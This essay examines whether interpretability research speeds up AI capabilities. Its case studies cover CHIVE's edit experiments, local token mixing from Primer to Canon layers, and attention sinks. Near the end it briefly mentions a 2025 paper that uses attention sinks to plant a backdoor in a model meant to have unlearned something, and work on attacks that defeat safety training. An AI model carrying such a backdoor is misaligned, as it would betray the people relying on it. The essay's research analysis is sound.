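Labs use interpretability on their own models, and Amodei's plans for it were partly commercial. He hoped it would eventually provide a kind of brain scan that reveals a model's tendency to deceive as well as its cognitive strengths and weaknesses, which would interest any capabilities team. He also announced that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations for decisions, and told competitors who disliked this to invest in the field themselves. This kind of advantage doesn't require a stronger model, since a bank that must by law explain its mortgage decisions might pay for a model it can explain even if a rival's model is more capable.

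In the published examples, developers mostly use interpretability tools to diagnose problems in models. For example, a natural language autoencoder helped Anthropic trace a model's language-switching fault to its training data. Anthropic also frequently uses such tools in the evaluations for its system cards, which describe how a new model performed in tests. Labs could in principle use them to choose training data that raises benchmark scores. One commenter on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* thought this would be relatively costly and that researchers usually already have a good idea of which data would help.

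It is uncertain how much the tools add to what engineers can already see. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour in a language model and runs experiments to explain it. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI model flags anything unexpected in them. An AI agent then investigates each case with 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, samples the model again, and measures the change in how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

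In one case, Gemma, a Google model, made a coding error that the agent attributed to misleading parameter names. The system can test that explanation by renaming the parameters and checking whether the error goes away. The researchers treat the written explanations as possibly wrong and use only the measured results of the edits.

They used these results to test three tools that read activations: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. All three had helped auditors find planted behaviours in earlier tests. In this test, an agent (Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments) received a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of the tools up to five times.

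None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even when the researchers tried to get the agents to use the tools better. The tools helped in some individual cases. In the Gemma example, the autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed the agent towards the misleading names. In other cases, the output left out the relevant information or misled the agent. It usually described the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that might have caused it, both of which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never stated that the feature caused the behaviour.

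This weakens the tool route for a common engineering task. An engineer who wants to know why a model makes some mistake can edit the prompt and run the model again, which shows the cause more reliably than reading its activations. CHIVE automates this process, so it can substitute for interpretability tools as well as test them. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models on the experiments' results, and both became considerably better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, including in a setting the training had not covered. If a lab can get good explanations from methods like these, a better activation-reading tool from a safety researcher helps it less.

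The tools could still be useful to a capabilities team despite this result. Most of the behaviours were simple, and sampling could answer every question. The experiment didn't test whether a tool can locate faulty training data or suggest a better architecture, and the agents could only read activations, not change them. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools can be valuable because no other method gives evidence about a model's internal states. They also point out that most system card case studies don't compare the tools with reading the transcript, which makes it hard to know how much the tools contributed.

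### AI agents as researchers

AI agents could speed up every other route. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Agents have improved most visibly at the programming that experiments require. Current benchmarks mainly test software engineering, so they provide little evidence about whether agents can generate good ideas or decide which to pursue. Early signs suggest that agents can help choose between ideas. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

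OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research, but considers automated alignment research and self-improving AI systems more urgent. Its chief scientist has written that current algorithms generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. Agents trained with these algorithms should therefore be good at experiments that end in a score, such as testing whether a change to attention lowers a model's prediction error, but worse at noticing when a puzzling pattern in the activations is worth a month's work.

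Labs already use AI for much of their programming. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of the new code at Google, and Amodei's remark that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. They also cite reports from Anthropic suggesting that AI can do some of the tasks expected of junior AI researchers.

It is hard to tell from this how often agents discover anything. An agent could write all of a lab's code while people still chose every idea. The companies making these claims also sell the coding tools. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far strong benchmark results translate into higher productivity, because fitting the tools into real work causes friction. They also found little data on how well AI systems troubleshoot large training runs, a skill the debugging route would need. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,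 expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

If agents are better at scored experiments than at noticing puzzles, they will shorten the rediscovery lag more for some insights than for others, and they may also bring milestones closer. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that without agents, labs would find an insight at a rate of 0.5 per year and reach the milestone in three years. The chance that nobody rediscovers the insight in time is then 22 per cent. Now suppose agents shorten the time to the milestone to two years. If they also triple the rate of discovery, because the insight is a small change with a measurable benefit, the chance falls to 5 per cent. If they don't affect the rate, because the insight depends on an idea that agents rarely have, the chance rises to 37 per cent. Agents can therefore strengthen the excuse that "the labs would have found it anyway" for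 some projects and weaken it for others.

Running more agents may not help much with the second kind of insight. Chan and colleagues note that a lab could run many copies of an automated researcher in parallel, limited by its compute. But copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, so their searches wouldn't be independent. They could still test a large share of the ideas that other people publish. That would shorten the adoption lag and make a lab more likely to use a safety researcher's finding at all, so *p* in the formula would rise along with λ. An agent can read a paper and run the experiment overnight, so a paper that lab engineers would once have overlooked might be tested within days.

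## Local token mixing: one improvement found many times

In a standard transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention. Giving each token direct access to the one or few tokens before it adds very little compute and makes the model better for the same amount of training. Since 2021, researchers at Google, Anthropic, Stanford, Baichuan and Meta have each built a version of this. Only some of them started from interpretability research, so this is a useful case for asking what that research added.

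### Why continuing a pattern takes two layers

If token A was followed by B earlier in a text, B is a good guess for the next token when A appears again. For example, if an article has mentioned "Dr Okafor", the next "Dr" is probably followed by "Okafor" too. An induction head is an attention head that makes this prediction by finding the earlier B and copying it. It works for any A and B, so a model can continue patterns that it never saw in training.

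The hard part is finding B. The head's query comes from the second A, so it could easily match other copies of A. But the head needs to attend to B, the token after the earlier A, and B's key comes from B's own residual stream. In the first layer, that stream contains nothing about the previous token, so the key can't show that B came after A.

Transformers solve this with two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the next token's residual stream, so B's residual stream also records that A came before it. The second, the induction head itself, can then search for a token that follows A. A one-layer transformer has no earlier head to do the copying. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the weights behind this two-layer mechanism have a fairly simple structure, and proved that in a simplified version of the problem, training moves them only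 within a 19-dimensional space.

Researchers at Anthropic first described induction heads in tiny models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then argued that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. The paper measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), and induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never formed induction heads and developed little in-context learning.

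### The smeared-key experiment

Two things that appear at the same time may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also tried an intervention. If induction needs two layers only because a key can't contain information about the previous token, then putting that information into the key should make one layer enough. They replaced each key with a mixture of the token's own key and the previous token's key:

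**new key of token *j* = *s* × (key of token *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key of token *j* − 1)**

The number *s* lies between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own value during training. Olsson and colleagues called these smeared keys.

Suppose that in the sequence X A B Y A, a query from A scores 4 against a key from A and 0 against any other key. With ordinary keys (*s* = 1), the last A attends almost entirely to the earlier A and to itself, and B gets less than 1 per cent of the attention. With *s* = 0, every key is the previous token's key, so the query matches only at B, which gets 93 per cent. The head then passes on B's value, and the model predicts B. With *s* = 0.5, B gets 31 per cent, the same as each of the two A's.

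As the theory predicted, one-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier in training than they did without smeared keys. Olsson and colleagues warned against concluding too much about large models from this, since other mechanisms could matter there too. Their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

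The change was meant to test an explanation, and the paper presents the wider project as a way of addressing safety problems. But the change adds one number per head and lets a model acquire a useful skill sooner, so it is also a hint about how to build better models. Under the spillover heuristics, this counts as research on architecture and training dynamics.

### Google's automated search

Google had published a more general version of the same change six months earlier, in September 2021. In *Primer*, So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) ran an automated architecture search that tried about 25,000 variants of the standard transformer to find ones that need less compute to train. They had to start from a working transformer because 78 per cent of random programs of the same length broke down within five minutes of training.

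The best design put a short convolution after the queries, keys and values in every attention head. The convolution replaces each entry in a token's key, for example, with a weighted sum of that entry's values at the token itself and at the two tokens before it, using learned weights. If the weight on the older of those two tokens is zero, the other weights sum to one, and the convolution applies only to keys, the result is a smeared key. So the Google design could already do what Anthropic's modified models did, although nobody had included induction in the search.

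Primer matched a standard design with 4.2 times less compute at 500 million parameters, and with a third of the compute at 1.9 billion. These figures combine all of Primer's changes, so they don't show how much the convolutions contributed by themselves. The most effective change was a different one, which squares the output of a simple function in the part of each layer that processes each token separately.

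The winning design also contained changes that did nothing, such as multiplying some activations by −1.12. To find out which changes mattered, So and colleagues had to remove them one by one. They then recommended the convolutions and the squaring as two easy additions to any transformer, and published the code. They were not the first to combine attention with convolutions, and they cite an earlier design with a similar arrangement.

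### From induction heads to H3

The next version came from people who wanted to replace attention. A state space model reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read, called its state. At each step it multiplies the old state by one matrix, multiplies the new input by another, and adds the results. It doesn't compare every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text only slightly more than doubles the computation. But in 2022, state space models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

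In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues, mostly from Stanford, tried to find out why by testing small models on two artificial tasks. In one, the model sees a special token followed by another token, and has to recall what followed the special token when it reappears. The other, associative recall, is similar but involves several pairs. Fu and colleagues chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve tasks like them accounts for most in-context learning.

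On the first task, two existing state space models scored 36 and 7 per cent, where random guessing would get 5. Attention scored 100. Fu and colleagues concluded that the state space models lacked two abilities, which were remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens with each other. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both:

**output = Q ⊙ D(S(K) ⊙ V)**

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. S is a state space model whose matrix moves each entry of its state down one place at every step, so the state holds the most recent inputs in order. D is another state space model, which can keep information for the rest of the text.

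In the sequence A B … A, when the layer reads B, S supplies the key of the previous token, A. The layer multiplies this key by B's value and stores the product in D as a record that B followed A. When A appears again, its query retrieves this record from D, and the layer outputs B. This is an induction head without attention, and it uses the previous token's key just as the smeared-key model does.

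H3 scored 100 per cent on the first task and 99.8 per cent on associative recall. It also did much better than the two older state space models on ordinary text. With about 125 million parameters, H3 had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the older models and 20.6 for the transformer.

Fu and colleagues got their best result, a perplexity of 19.6, from a hybrid in which two of the twelve layers used attention. This was better than the transformer, but the H3 layer added little. When they gave two attention layers to the older model that had scored 7 per cent on the induction task, its perplexity was 19.8. The H3 layer may have added so little because two attention layers are enough to form induction heads.

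In this case, the paper explicitly draws on interpretability. Besides its choice of tasks, it includes a sketch of how a two-layer attention model solves associative recall, and the researchers say the induction-head paper inspired this sketch. But they credit associative recall itself to another paper, and they took the overall form of their layer from earlier work on more efficient kinds of attention.

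### H3's descendants, and RWKV

Several later designs borrowed from H3. Hyena (2023), another substitute for attention, builds on it, and its paper thanks Olsson and colleagues. Mamba, a state space model from the same year, applies a short convolution after its input projections, the point where a transformer computes queries, keys and values. According to *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2025), Mamba follows H3 in this, as do two other substitutes for attention, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. Some large open models now combine attention with these designs. Falcon-H1 uses Mamba2, a later version of Mamba, and Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet.

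RWKV, a language model that also works without standard attention, uses token shift, which blends each token's vector with the previous token's. The RWKV paper appeared in 2023, but the idea may be older. It is unclear whether research on induction heads influenced token shift.

### Baichuan's shifted keys and values

The Chinese AI company Baichuan came to the idea through interpretability. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, began from the fact that induction takes two layers and asked whether a slight change to attention would let one layer do it. They remarked that many people had analysed induction heads but few had used the analysis to improve transformers. Their change is:

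**new K = α₁K + α₂ Shift(K)**
**new V = β₁V + β₂ Shift(V)**

Shift moves every list along by one token, giving each token the previous token's key or value. The four weights are learned separately for each pair of keys and values. The first line is a smeared key, except that its two weights need not sum to one. The second line does the same for values. If α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, the head attends to the token after A and returns its value, which is induction.

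Xu and colleagues proved that a single layer with one head of this kind can compute an idealised version of induction exactly. The corresponding construction for standard attention uses two layers and twice the width, and only approximates it. Both results show what is sufficient, so they don't prove that standard attention needs the extra width. In a small experiment, though, a one-layer model with the change learned induction much faster than a standard two-layer model, and a standard one-layer model struggled to learn it at all.

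They then trained larger models. With 2.9 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the average score over eight benchmarks rose from 36.5 to 38.6. With 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, it rose from 38.1 to 38.8. Most of the experiments were run only once and on private data, so differences this small could partly be luck. But when Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with five random seeds, the modified model had the lower training error every time.

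Induction may not fully explain the gain. In the trained 2.9-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues checked which token each key and value drew on most, across 128 key-value pairs. Only 17 pairs had the arrangement for induction, in which the key comes mainly from the previous token and the value from the current one. In 102 pairs, the key and value came mainly from the same token. A few good induction heads may be all a model needs, or the theory may have led them to a change that helps mostly for other reasons.

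### Canon layers

At Meta, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu was trying to find out which architectures are best without paying for huge training runs. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, from May 2025, he trained small models on artificial tasks that each test a single skill. In one task, the model is given a scrambled list of links between items and must output the item several steps after a given one, without writing out the steps in between. He found that transformers handled even simple recall inefficiently because information can't move directly between neighbouring tokens within a layer. He added a component called the Canon layer to allow this, and transformers could then follow two to four times as many steps.

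A Canon layer replaces a token's vector *h* with a weighted sum over the token and the three tokens before it:

**new *h*(*t*) = *w*₀ ⊙ *h*(*t*) + *w*₁ ⊙ *h*(*t* − 1) + *w*₂ ⊙ *h*(*t* − 2) + *w*₃ ⊙ *h*(*t* − 3)**

Each weight *w* is a learned list of numbers, one for each entry of the vector, so each entry has its own mixture. In the version Allen-Zhu recommends, the layer adds this sum to the original vector. It can go in four places in each transformer layer, including after the queries, keys and values, where Primer has its convolutions. Having some mixing seems to matter more than the exact weights, since even fixed random weights gave large gains.

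Part 4.2 tests the idea on ordinary text at a much larger scale. Allen-Zhu trained 16 transformers based on Llama, Meta's open design, in eight matched pairs. Both models in a pair were trained on the same data in the same order with the same learning rate, but only one had Canon layers. The table shows each model's results at the better of two learning rates. The benchmark average covers 13 tests of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU, a widely used exam in many subjects. The last column shows how much less training text the Canon model needed to reach the standard model's final MMLU score.

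| Parameters, training tokens | Benchmark average | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

Canon raises the benchmark average by 0.8 to 1.5 points, and in every setting the worse of the two Canon runs beat the better of the two standard runs. Smaller experiments had failed to show the gain reliably. The saving of about 30 per cent at 8 billion parameters is easier to interpret than the gain in points. It doesn't appear to shrink as models grow, though Allen-Zhu notes that three model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

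Local mixing may not account for all of this saving. The Canon models also used less of the standard method for encoding token positions, because Allen-Zhu had found that Canon layers partly replace it. The comparison therefore tests both changes together. The saving was also measured on one exam, and a different measure might give a different figure.

Canon layers add at most 0.15 per cent to a transformer's parameters and, with well-optimised code, 2 to 3 per cent to the time per training step. If a model needs 28 per cent fewer tokens and each takes 3 per cent longer to process, effective compute rises by a factor of about 1.35. If frontier effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, this gain would bring a milestone forward by at most 40 days, even if nobody ever rediscovered the technique. That figure also assumes frontier models have no local mixing yet.

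Canon layers helped most with finding information in a text. In one test, the model has to give one of five people's birth years, which are scattered through unrelated Wikipedia text. With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, the standard 1.3-billion-parameter transformer was right 40 per cent of the time and the Canon version 93 per cent. We would expect this if local mixing makes induction easier, although the change to position encoding may also have contributed.

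### Rediscovery without recognition

Part 4.2 also includes a less obvious kind of rediscovery. Gated linear attention keeps a simple running memory, and Gated DeltaNet adds a more elaborate rule for correcting what that memory already contains. Allen-Zhu improved both designs and gave them the same resources. Gated DeltaNet was ahead by up to 1.1 points at every size without Canon layers, but adding them to both designs brought the two within 0.3 points of each other, with almost identical training curves.

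Allen-Zhu thinks much of the elaborate machinery had been mixing neighbouring tokens. If so, its designers got part of the benefit of local mixing without realising it. Both models already had one short convolution per layer, so these results concern the benefit of mixing tokens in more places.

A safety researcher who publishes a clean explanation of local mixing therefore adds less if a lab's models already do much of it indirectly. Counting papers that describe the same idea would miss such substitutes and make rediscovery look slower than it is.

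### Which versions were independent

The table lists the versions in order of date and shows whether each one depended on research into induction heads.

| Version | Date | How its designers reached it | Independent of induction-head research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primer | September 2021 | Automated search at Google | Yes |
| Smeared keys | March 2022 | Test of a theory at Anthropic | No, part of it |
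| H3 | December 2022 | Recall tasks, mostly at Stanford | No, credits it |
| Hyena | 2023 | Built on H3 | No, credits it |
| RWKV's token shift | 2023 or earlier | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mamba's convolution | 2023 | Followed H3 | No, through H3 |
| KV shifting attention | 2024 | Analysis of induction heads at Baichuan | No, credits it |
| Canon layers | May 2025 | Artificial tasks at Meta | Partly |

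Canon layers are hard to classify. Allen-Zhu's method didn't involve looking inside trained models, and he traces the work to discussions at a workshop in October 2023 and to an earlier idea about uniform attention. But the models he tested included Mamba2, which already had a convolution descended from H3. When he removed it, Mamba2's performance fell to that of gated linear attention. His tasks therefore showed how important an existing component was and where else to put it.

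The eight versions are therefore much weaker evidence of rediscovery than eight independent discoveries would be. Only Primer is clearly independent of the induction-head research. The smeared key probably didn't depend on Primer either, since it follows directly from the reason induction takes two layers. That leaves two separate origins within six months and two doubtful cases, a small sample for estimating a rate.

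Still, Google had published the operation in Primer, with code, before Anthropic published the smeared-key experiment. Any lab could have added short convolutions to its transformers in 2021, even if Anthropic's researchers had never studied induction heads.

### The argument over H3

H3 worried some safety researchers because it seemed to be a real example of spillover, and it was one reason Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post about whether to publish interpretability research. A later forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), started a longer debate. Its author expected that H3 and Hyena would probably not speed up AI progress much and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the best available. But the author took the risks of publishing more seriously because H3 and Hyena showed that understanding models can lead to capability improvements.

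Lawrence Chan replied that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. He wrote that other capabilities researchers had credited interpretability before, but as far as he knew, none of those ideas had contributed to state-of-the-art models or led to real advances, especially not ones that persisted with scale. He thought almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks were subject to the "bitter lesson", the argument that general methods with more computation eventually beat hand-designed structure. When someone asked for exceptions other than attention, the examples were residual connections, better position encodings and layer normalisation, which keeps activations at a steady size. Chan also acknowledged that, because so few advances last, a single one inspired by interpretability could have a very large effect.

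Another commenter was more worried. They expected capabilities researchers to make more use of any given interpretability result, because improving capabilities is easier than alignment and more people work on it. They added that papers using interpretability to improve capabilities already far outnumbered those using it for alignment. Someone objected that the conclusion doesn't clearly follow from the first argument, because one more way to achieve something may not help at all if many already exist, while a single workable approach to a hard problem can be hugely valuable.

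Local mixing fits this objection well. Researchers could find it through automated search, artificial tasks or interpretability, so interpretability added less than it would have as the only route.

Later evidence gives less support to Chan's claim about scale. In Allen-Zhu's runs, the gain from local mixing persisted up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, even though local mixing is the sort of small, hand-designed structure that the bitter lesson is a warning about. According to Allen-Zhu, two much larger open models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion, have added short convolutions since he released his results. Marin applies them to keys, and Inkling to keys and values. Both also mix neighbouring tokens in the outputs of the attention and non-attention parts of each layer.

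Local mixing therefore seems to belong on the list of exceptions. None of these results existed in 2023, so they don't mean Chan was wrong then. They also don't show that an interpretability-inspired advance has persisted, because Inkling's and Marin's developers could have taken the idea from Primer, H3's descendants or Canon layers. Their use of a convolution shows that they thought it was worth having, but not how much it helped.

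The forum post's prediction about H3's type of architecture has proved partly correct. Models without attention still have a serious weakness in recall. In the birth-year test, substitutes for attention had almost perfect recall without unrelated text, but with 500 tokens of it their accuracy was between 72 and 98 per cent, depending on the model, while transformers stayed above 99. H3 had passed recall tests on sequences of only 20 to 30 tokens, so its perfect scores were weak evidence of how it would do on longer texts. But some of the largest open models are now hybrids that combine attention with H3's descendants, a greater success than either Chan or the post's author seems to have expected.

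### What the interpretability work added

One participant in the forum debate asked what mechanistic interpretability contributes to a capability advance when researchers could simply study how models behave. The answer was that it probably contributes inspiration, as with H3 and Hyena. In H3's case, it also contributed an explanation and a test. Google's Primer search had found the operation without explaining it. Research on induction heads explained it and provided a test that people could apply to other architectures. Fu and colleagues used this test to find out what state space models were missing, which they could not have learned from Primer alone.

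They might have found out some other way. Associative recall already existed as a test, state space models were more than three perplexity points behind transformers, and several groups were trying to close the gap. One of them would probably have tried recall tasks within a few years, and quite possibly sooner. But as far as the citations show, nobody did before Olsson and colleagues published, so we can't measure the delay from the published record as we can for the convolution itself.

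The Baichuan case is stronger evidence that explanations matter. Xu and colleagues compared their change with a baseline that the company had designed for production, which had no local mixing. By then Primer and its code had been public for three years, and So and colleagues had specifically recommended the convolutions as easy to add. The Baichuan team finally tried local mixing because of an account from interpretability research of why induction takes two layers.

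Other developers were slow too. Allen-Zhu describes architectures without this kind of local mixing as still typical, and the very large open models he names as having added it came more than four years after Primer. Safety researchers who assume that a lab will use whatever its industry has published could therefore be wrong by years, and a clear explanation of an old finding could still cause spillover.

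All of this evidence comes from models whose designs are public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish the full architectures of their frontier models, so they may have used short convolutions since 2021, or may have tested them and found no benefit on top of the models' other components. If Google's product teams adopted Primer's convolutions soon after their colleagues found them, the induction-head research played no part in that decision, and the slow adoption elsewhere was mostly among developers behind the frontier.

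## Attention sinks: findings from outside safety research

Attention sinks are a cleaner test than local mixing of whether labs would have found an insight without safety researchers, because Anthropic's research on induction heads influenced many of the later versions of local mixing. Attention sinks are also a discovery about the internals of transformers, and some released models now contain fixes for them, but most of the work on them came from people who wanted models to be smaller, faster or easier to train.

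An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of a model's attention whatever the text is about. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that in a language model with 15 billion parameters, an average of 46.7 per cent of attention went to the first token, and in one layer 83 per cent did.

### Why attention collects on the first token

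Suppose a head is processing the third token of a text, and none of the three tokens it can attend to is useful. Its attention weights must still sum to one. For simplicity, let each token's value be a single number: 0 for the first, 6 for the second and 3 for the third. If all three scores are 0, each token gets a third of the weight and the head outputs 3, which is noise for the later layers. If the first token scores 5 instead, its weight rises to about 0.987, the other two get less than 0.007 each, and the output drops to 0.06, so the head contributes almost nothing.

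This only works if the first token's value is close to zero. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that a sink's value tends to be near zero in trained models. The first token is also a convenient choice because every later token can attend to it.

Sinks often come with massive activations, which are a few entries in a token's residual stream that grow hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the two are connected in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layers apply the same transformation to it in every text. This pushes it towards a direction that one or two early layers amplify enormously. In seven models, at least 98 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when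 placed first, but they rarely did so in other positions.

The huge entries stay in the residual stream until a late layer adds nearly equal ones with the opposite sign. The model rescales each token's list of entries to a standard size before every attention step. When a few entries are huge, rescaling shrinks the rest to almost nothing, so the first token's rescaled list is nearly the same in every text. Its key is then nearly constant, and a head can learn queries that match it by default.

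Massive activations make quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits, less accurate. In the model that Qiu and colleagues measured, the largest activation averaged 1,053 across layers. If an 8-bit format spaces its levels evenly between −1,053 and 1,053, neighbouring levels are about 8 apart, and every value between −4 and 4 rounds to zero, which can erase most of the useful information.

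### Who found them, and what they wanted

Researchers found the outliers before they understood the sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2021 study of GPT-2 with first finding the outliers, while Sun and colleagues trace early evidence to another 2021 study, of Google's language model BERT. In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues had to work around the outliers to run large models with 8-bit numbers.

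In 2023, Yelysei Bondarenko and two colleagues at Qualcomm explained the outliers by connecting them to attention heads that need to output nothing. They tried two remedies, letting softmax return exact zeros and adding a gate to attention. Qiu and colleagues describe this as the closest work to their own, though Qualcomm was mainly interested in quantization because it makes chips for phones.

A month after the Qualcomm paper, Evan Miller proposed a simpler change on his personal website. He added 1 to the denominator of softmax:

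**weight of token *i* = e^(score of *i*) / (1 + sum of e^(score) over all tokens)**

If all three tokens in the example score −5, ordinary softmax still gives each a third of the weight. Miller's version gives each less than 0.007, and the output is again about 0.06. The head no longer needs a sink because its weights can sum to almost zero.

Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, mostly at MIT and Meta, found the same phenomenon while trying to let chatbots handle endless conversations without running out of memory. A model normally keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache, which grows with the text. The obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that this works until the first few tokens drop out of the cache,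 when the model's perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude. The heads have lost their sink and must spread the attention it received over tokens with real content. Xiao and colleagues found that permanently keeping four initial tokens fixes the problem. They called their method StreamingLLM and gave attention sinks their name.

In the same week of September 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues at Meta and the French institute Inria published a similar finding about image models. These models cut a picture into patches and treat them like tokens. The models were using some uninformative patches for storage, and those patches had unusually large activations. The researchers fixed this by adding spare tokens, called registers, for the models to use instead. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Meta described massive activations systematically and showed that they occur on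 the same tokens as sinks.

None of this work had safety as its stated purpose. The closest link to safety research is Zico Kolter, a co-author of the 2024 study, who has also worked on attacks that defeat models' safety training. Private motives are harder to check, but quantization, long conversations and clean image features are all ordinary engineering goals. Safety and security researchers took up sinks later. For example, Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 paper about using sinks to plant a backdoor in a model that is supposed to have unlearned something.

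Miller was responding to the Qualcomm paper, so those two count as one discovery. StreamingLLM and the register paper started from different problems and seem to have been independent of each other. That makes three discoveries of roughly the same insight in about three months. A safety researcher who published an account of attention sinks in June 2023 would have been only about three months ahead of the next group.

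### Qwen's gate

The most thorough test of a fix came two years later from Alibaba's Qwen team, working with researchers at Edinburgh, Stanford, MIT and Tsinghua. Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention. A gate multiplies each entry by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. The best version acts on the output of each head:

**gated output = attention output ⊙ sigmoid(*XW*)**

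Here *X* is the current token's rescaled residual stream, *W* is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. In the three-token example, the head could leave its attention weights equal and multiply its output of 3 by a gate of 0.02, which again gives 0.06.

The table shows the main variants in the 15-billion-parameter model, which uses about 2.5 billion of its parameters for each token. The models trained on 400 billion tokens.

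| Gate | Attention on first token | Average largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On head outputs, separate for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On head outputs, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On head outputs, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On head outputs, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

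The gate has to depend on the current token, differ between heads and be able to close almost completely. In the best version its average value was 0.116, so it was mostly closed. Gating the values nearly removed the massive activations but left much of the sink, which suggests that sinks don't need massive activations.

In the last row, a gate that stays at least half open left the sink almost intact but still delivered nearly half of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's position between two matrix multiplications. In standard attention, nothing separates the two, so they collapse into a single, more limited multiplication, which the gate prevents. Removing the sink may therefore have contributed only a modest part of the gain.

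Still, adding the gate improved the model more than adding 400 million parameters elsewhere did, and it slowed the model by less than 2 per cent. It also made training more stable. In one test with a trillion tokens, the standard 1.7-billion-parameter model failed to train at a high learning rate, while the gated one trained successfully and did better than the standard model had at a lower rate. The advantage may shrink with longer training. With 1.7 billion parameters, perplexity improved by 0.095 after 400 billion tokens and by 0.050 after 3.5 trillion, although the training settings also differed. Qiu and colleagues don't convert these improvements into compute saved, so we can't use them directly in the formula for how far an insight moves a milestone.

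Qiu and colleagues took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens, and then extended their range to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how they encode positions. On RULER, a set of artificial tests of how well models use long texts, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the standard model 31.7. Before the extension, the two had scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5), so the sink did little harm within the length the models had trained on. Qiu and colleagues suspect that a standard model relies on its sink to balance attention and can't readjust when the position encoding changes, but they have no rigorous explanation.

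The Qwen team seems to have found the gate mainly by trial and error. Gates are among the oldest components in neural networks, and the researchers used measurements of attention to explain why one position for the gate worked best. Qualcomm's gate had been published two years earlier, but it had been tested mostly on smaller models of a different type. As with short convolutions, the idea was published well before anyone showed convincingly that it was worth adding to a large language model.

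### Fixes in released models

At least one frontier developer has used a fix for attention sinks. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, the larger with 116.8 billion parameters (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). OpenAI's *gpt oss* documentation says that each attention head has a learned term in the denominator of its softmax, which lets the head attend to nothing. OpenAI compares the term to attention sinks and to off-by-one attention, the usual name for Miller's proposal. The main difference from Miller's version is that each head learns its own number instead of using 1.

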